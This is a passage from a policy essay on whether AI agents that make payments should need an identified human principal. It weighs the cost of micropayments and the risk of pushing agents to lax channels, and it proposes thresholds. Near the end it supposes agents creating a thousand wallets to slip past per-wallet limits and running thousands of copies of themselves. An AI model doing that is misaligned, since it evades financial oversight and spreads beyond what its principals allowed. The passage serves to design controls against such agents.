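Opponents reply that identity checks would destroy useful trade in very small payments. The average x402 payment on the Base network was 32 cents, so a $1 check would cost about three times as much as the purchase. Gong, who favours accountability, also sees value in letting agents pay for small digital services without opening an account for each one. Checks would also exclude some people without documents and create records of what everyone's agents buy.

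This objection is much weaker if a wallet provider identifies the principal once and then vouches for the agent at every sale. The seller would learn that the principal's identity had been checked, but not the principal's name. AP2 and Verifiable Intent already let each company see only the information it needs. The cost per payment would be very small, although people without identity documents would still need another way to get access.

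The other objection is that strict rules would push agents into channels with fewer controls, such as the lax exchanges Marino and Juels warn about. Earlier restrictions have had similar effects. NCSoft's bans led some gold farmers to steal identities, and MoneyGram's suspension at some Walmarts pushed fraudsters towards gift cards.

Some developers would ignore the rule, but it could still be worthwhile because an agent confined to unregulated channels has fewer customers and fewer things to buy. The greater danger is that honest users would also move to those channels if the rule were burdensome, bringing in more money and making harmful agents harder to spot.

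The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many honest users would leave, which nobody has measured. A sensible compromise would require an identified principal for large balances, cash-outs and large purchases of computing power, but exempt very small purchases. A limit on each wallet would not be enough, because an agent can create a thousand wallets for free. Exchanges and hosting companies would have to apply the rule to the combined total of what they sell to what appears to be the same customer. Hosting companies are well placed to do this, because an agent running thousands of copies of itself needs thousands of machines, however it pays for them.
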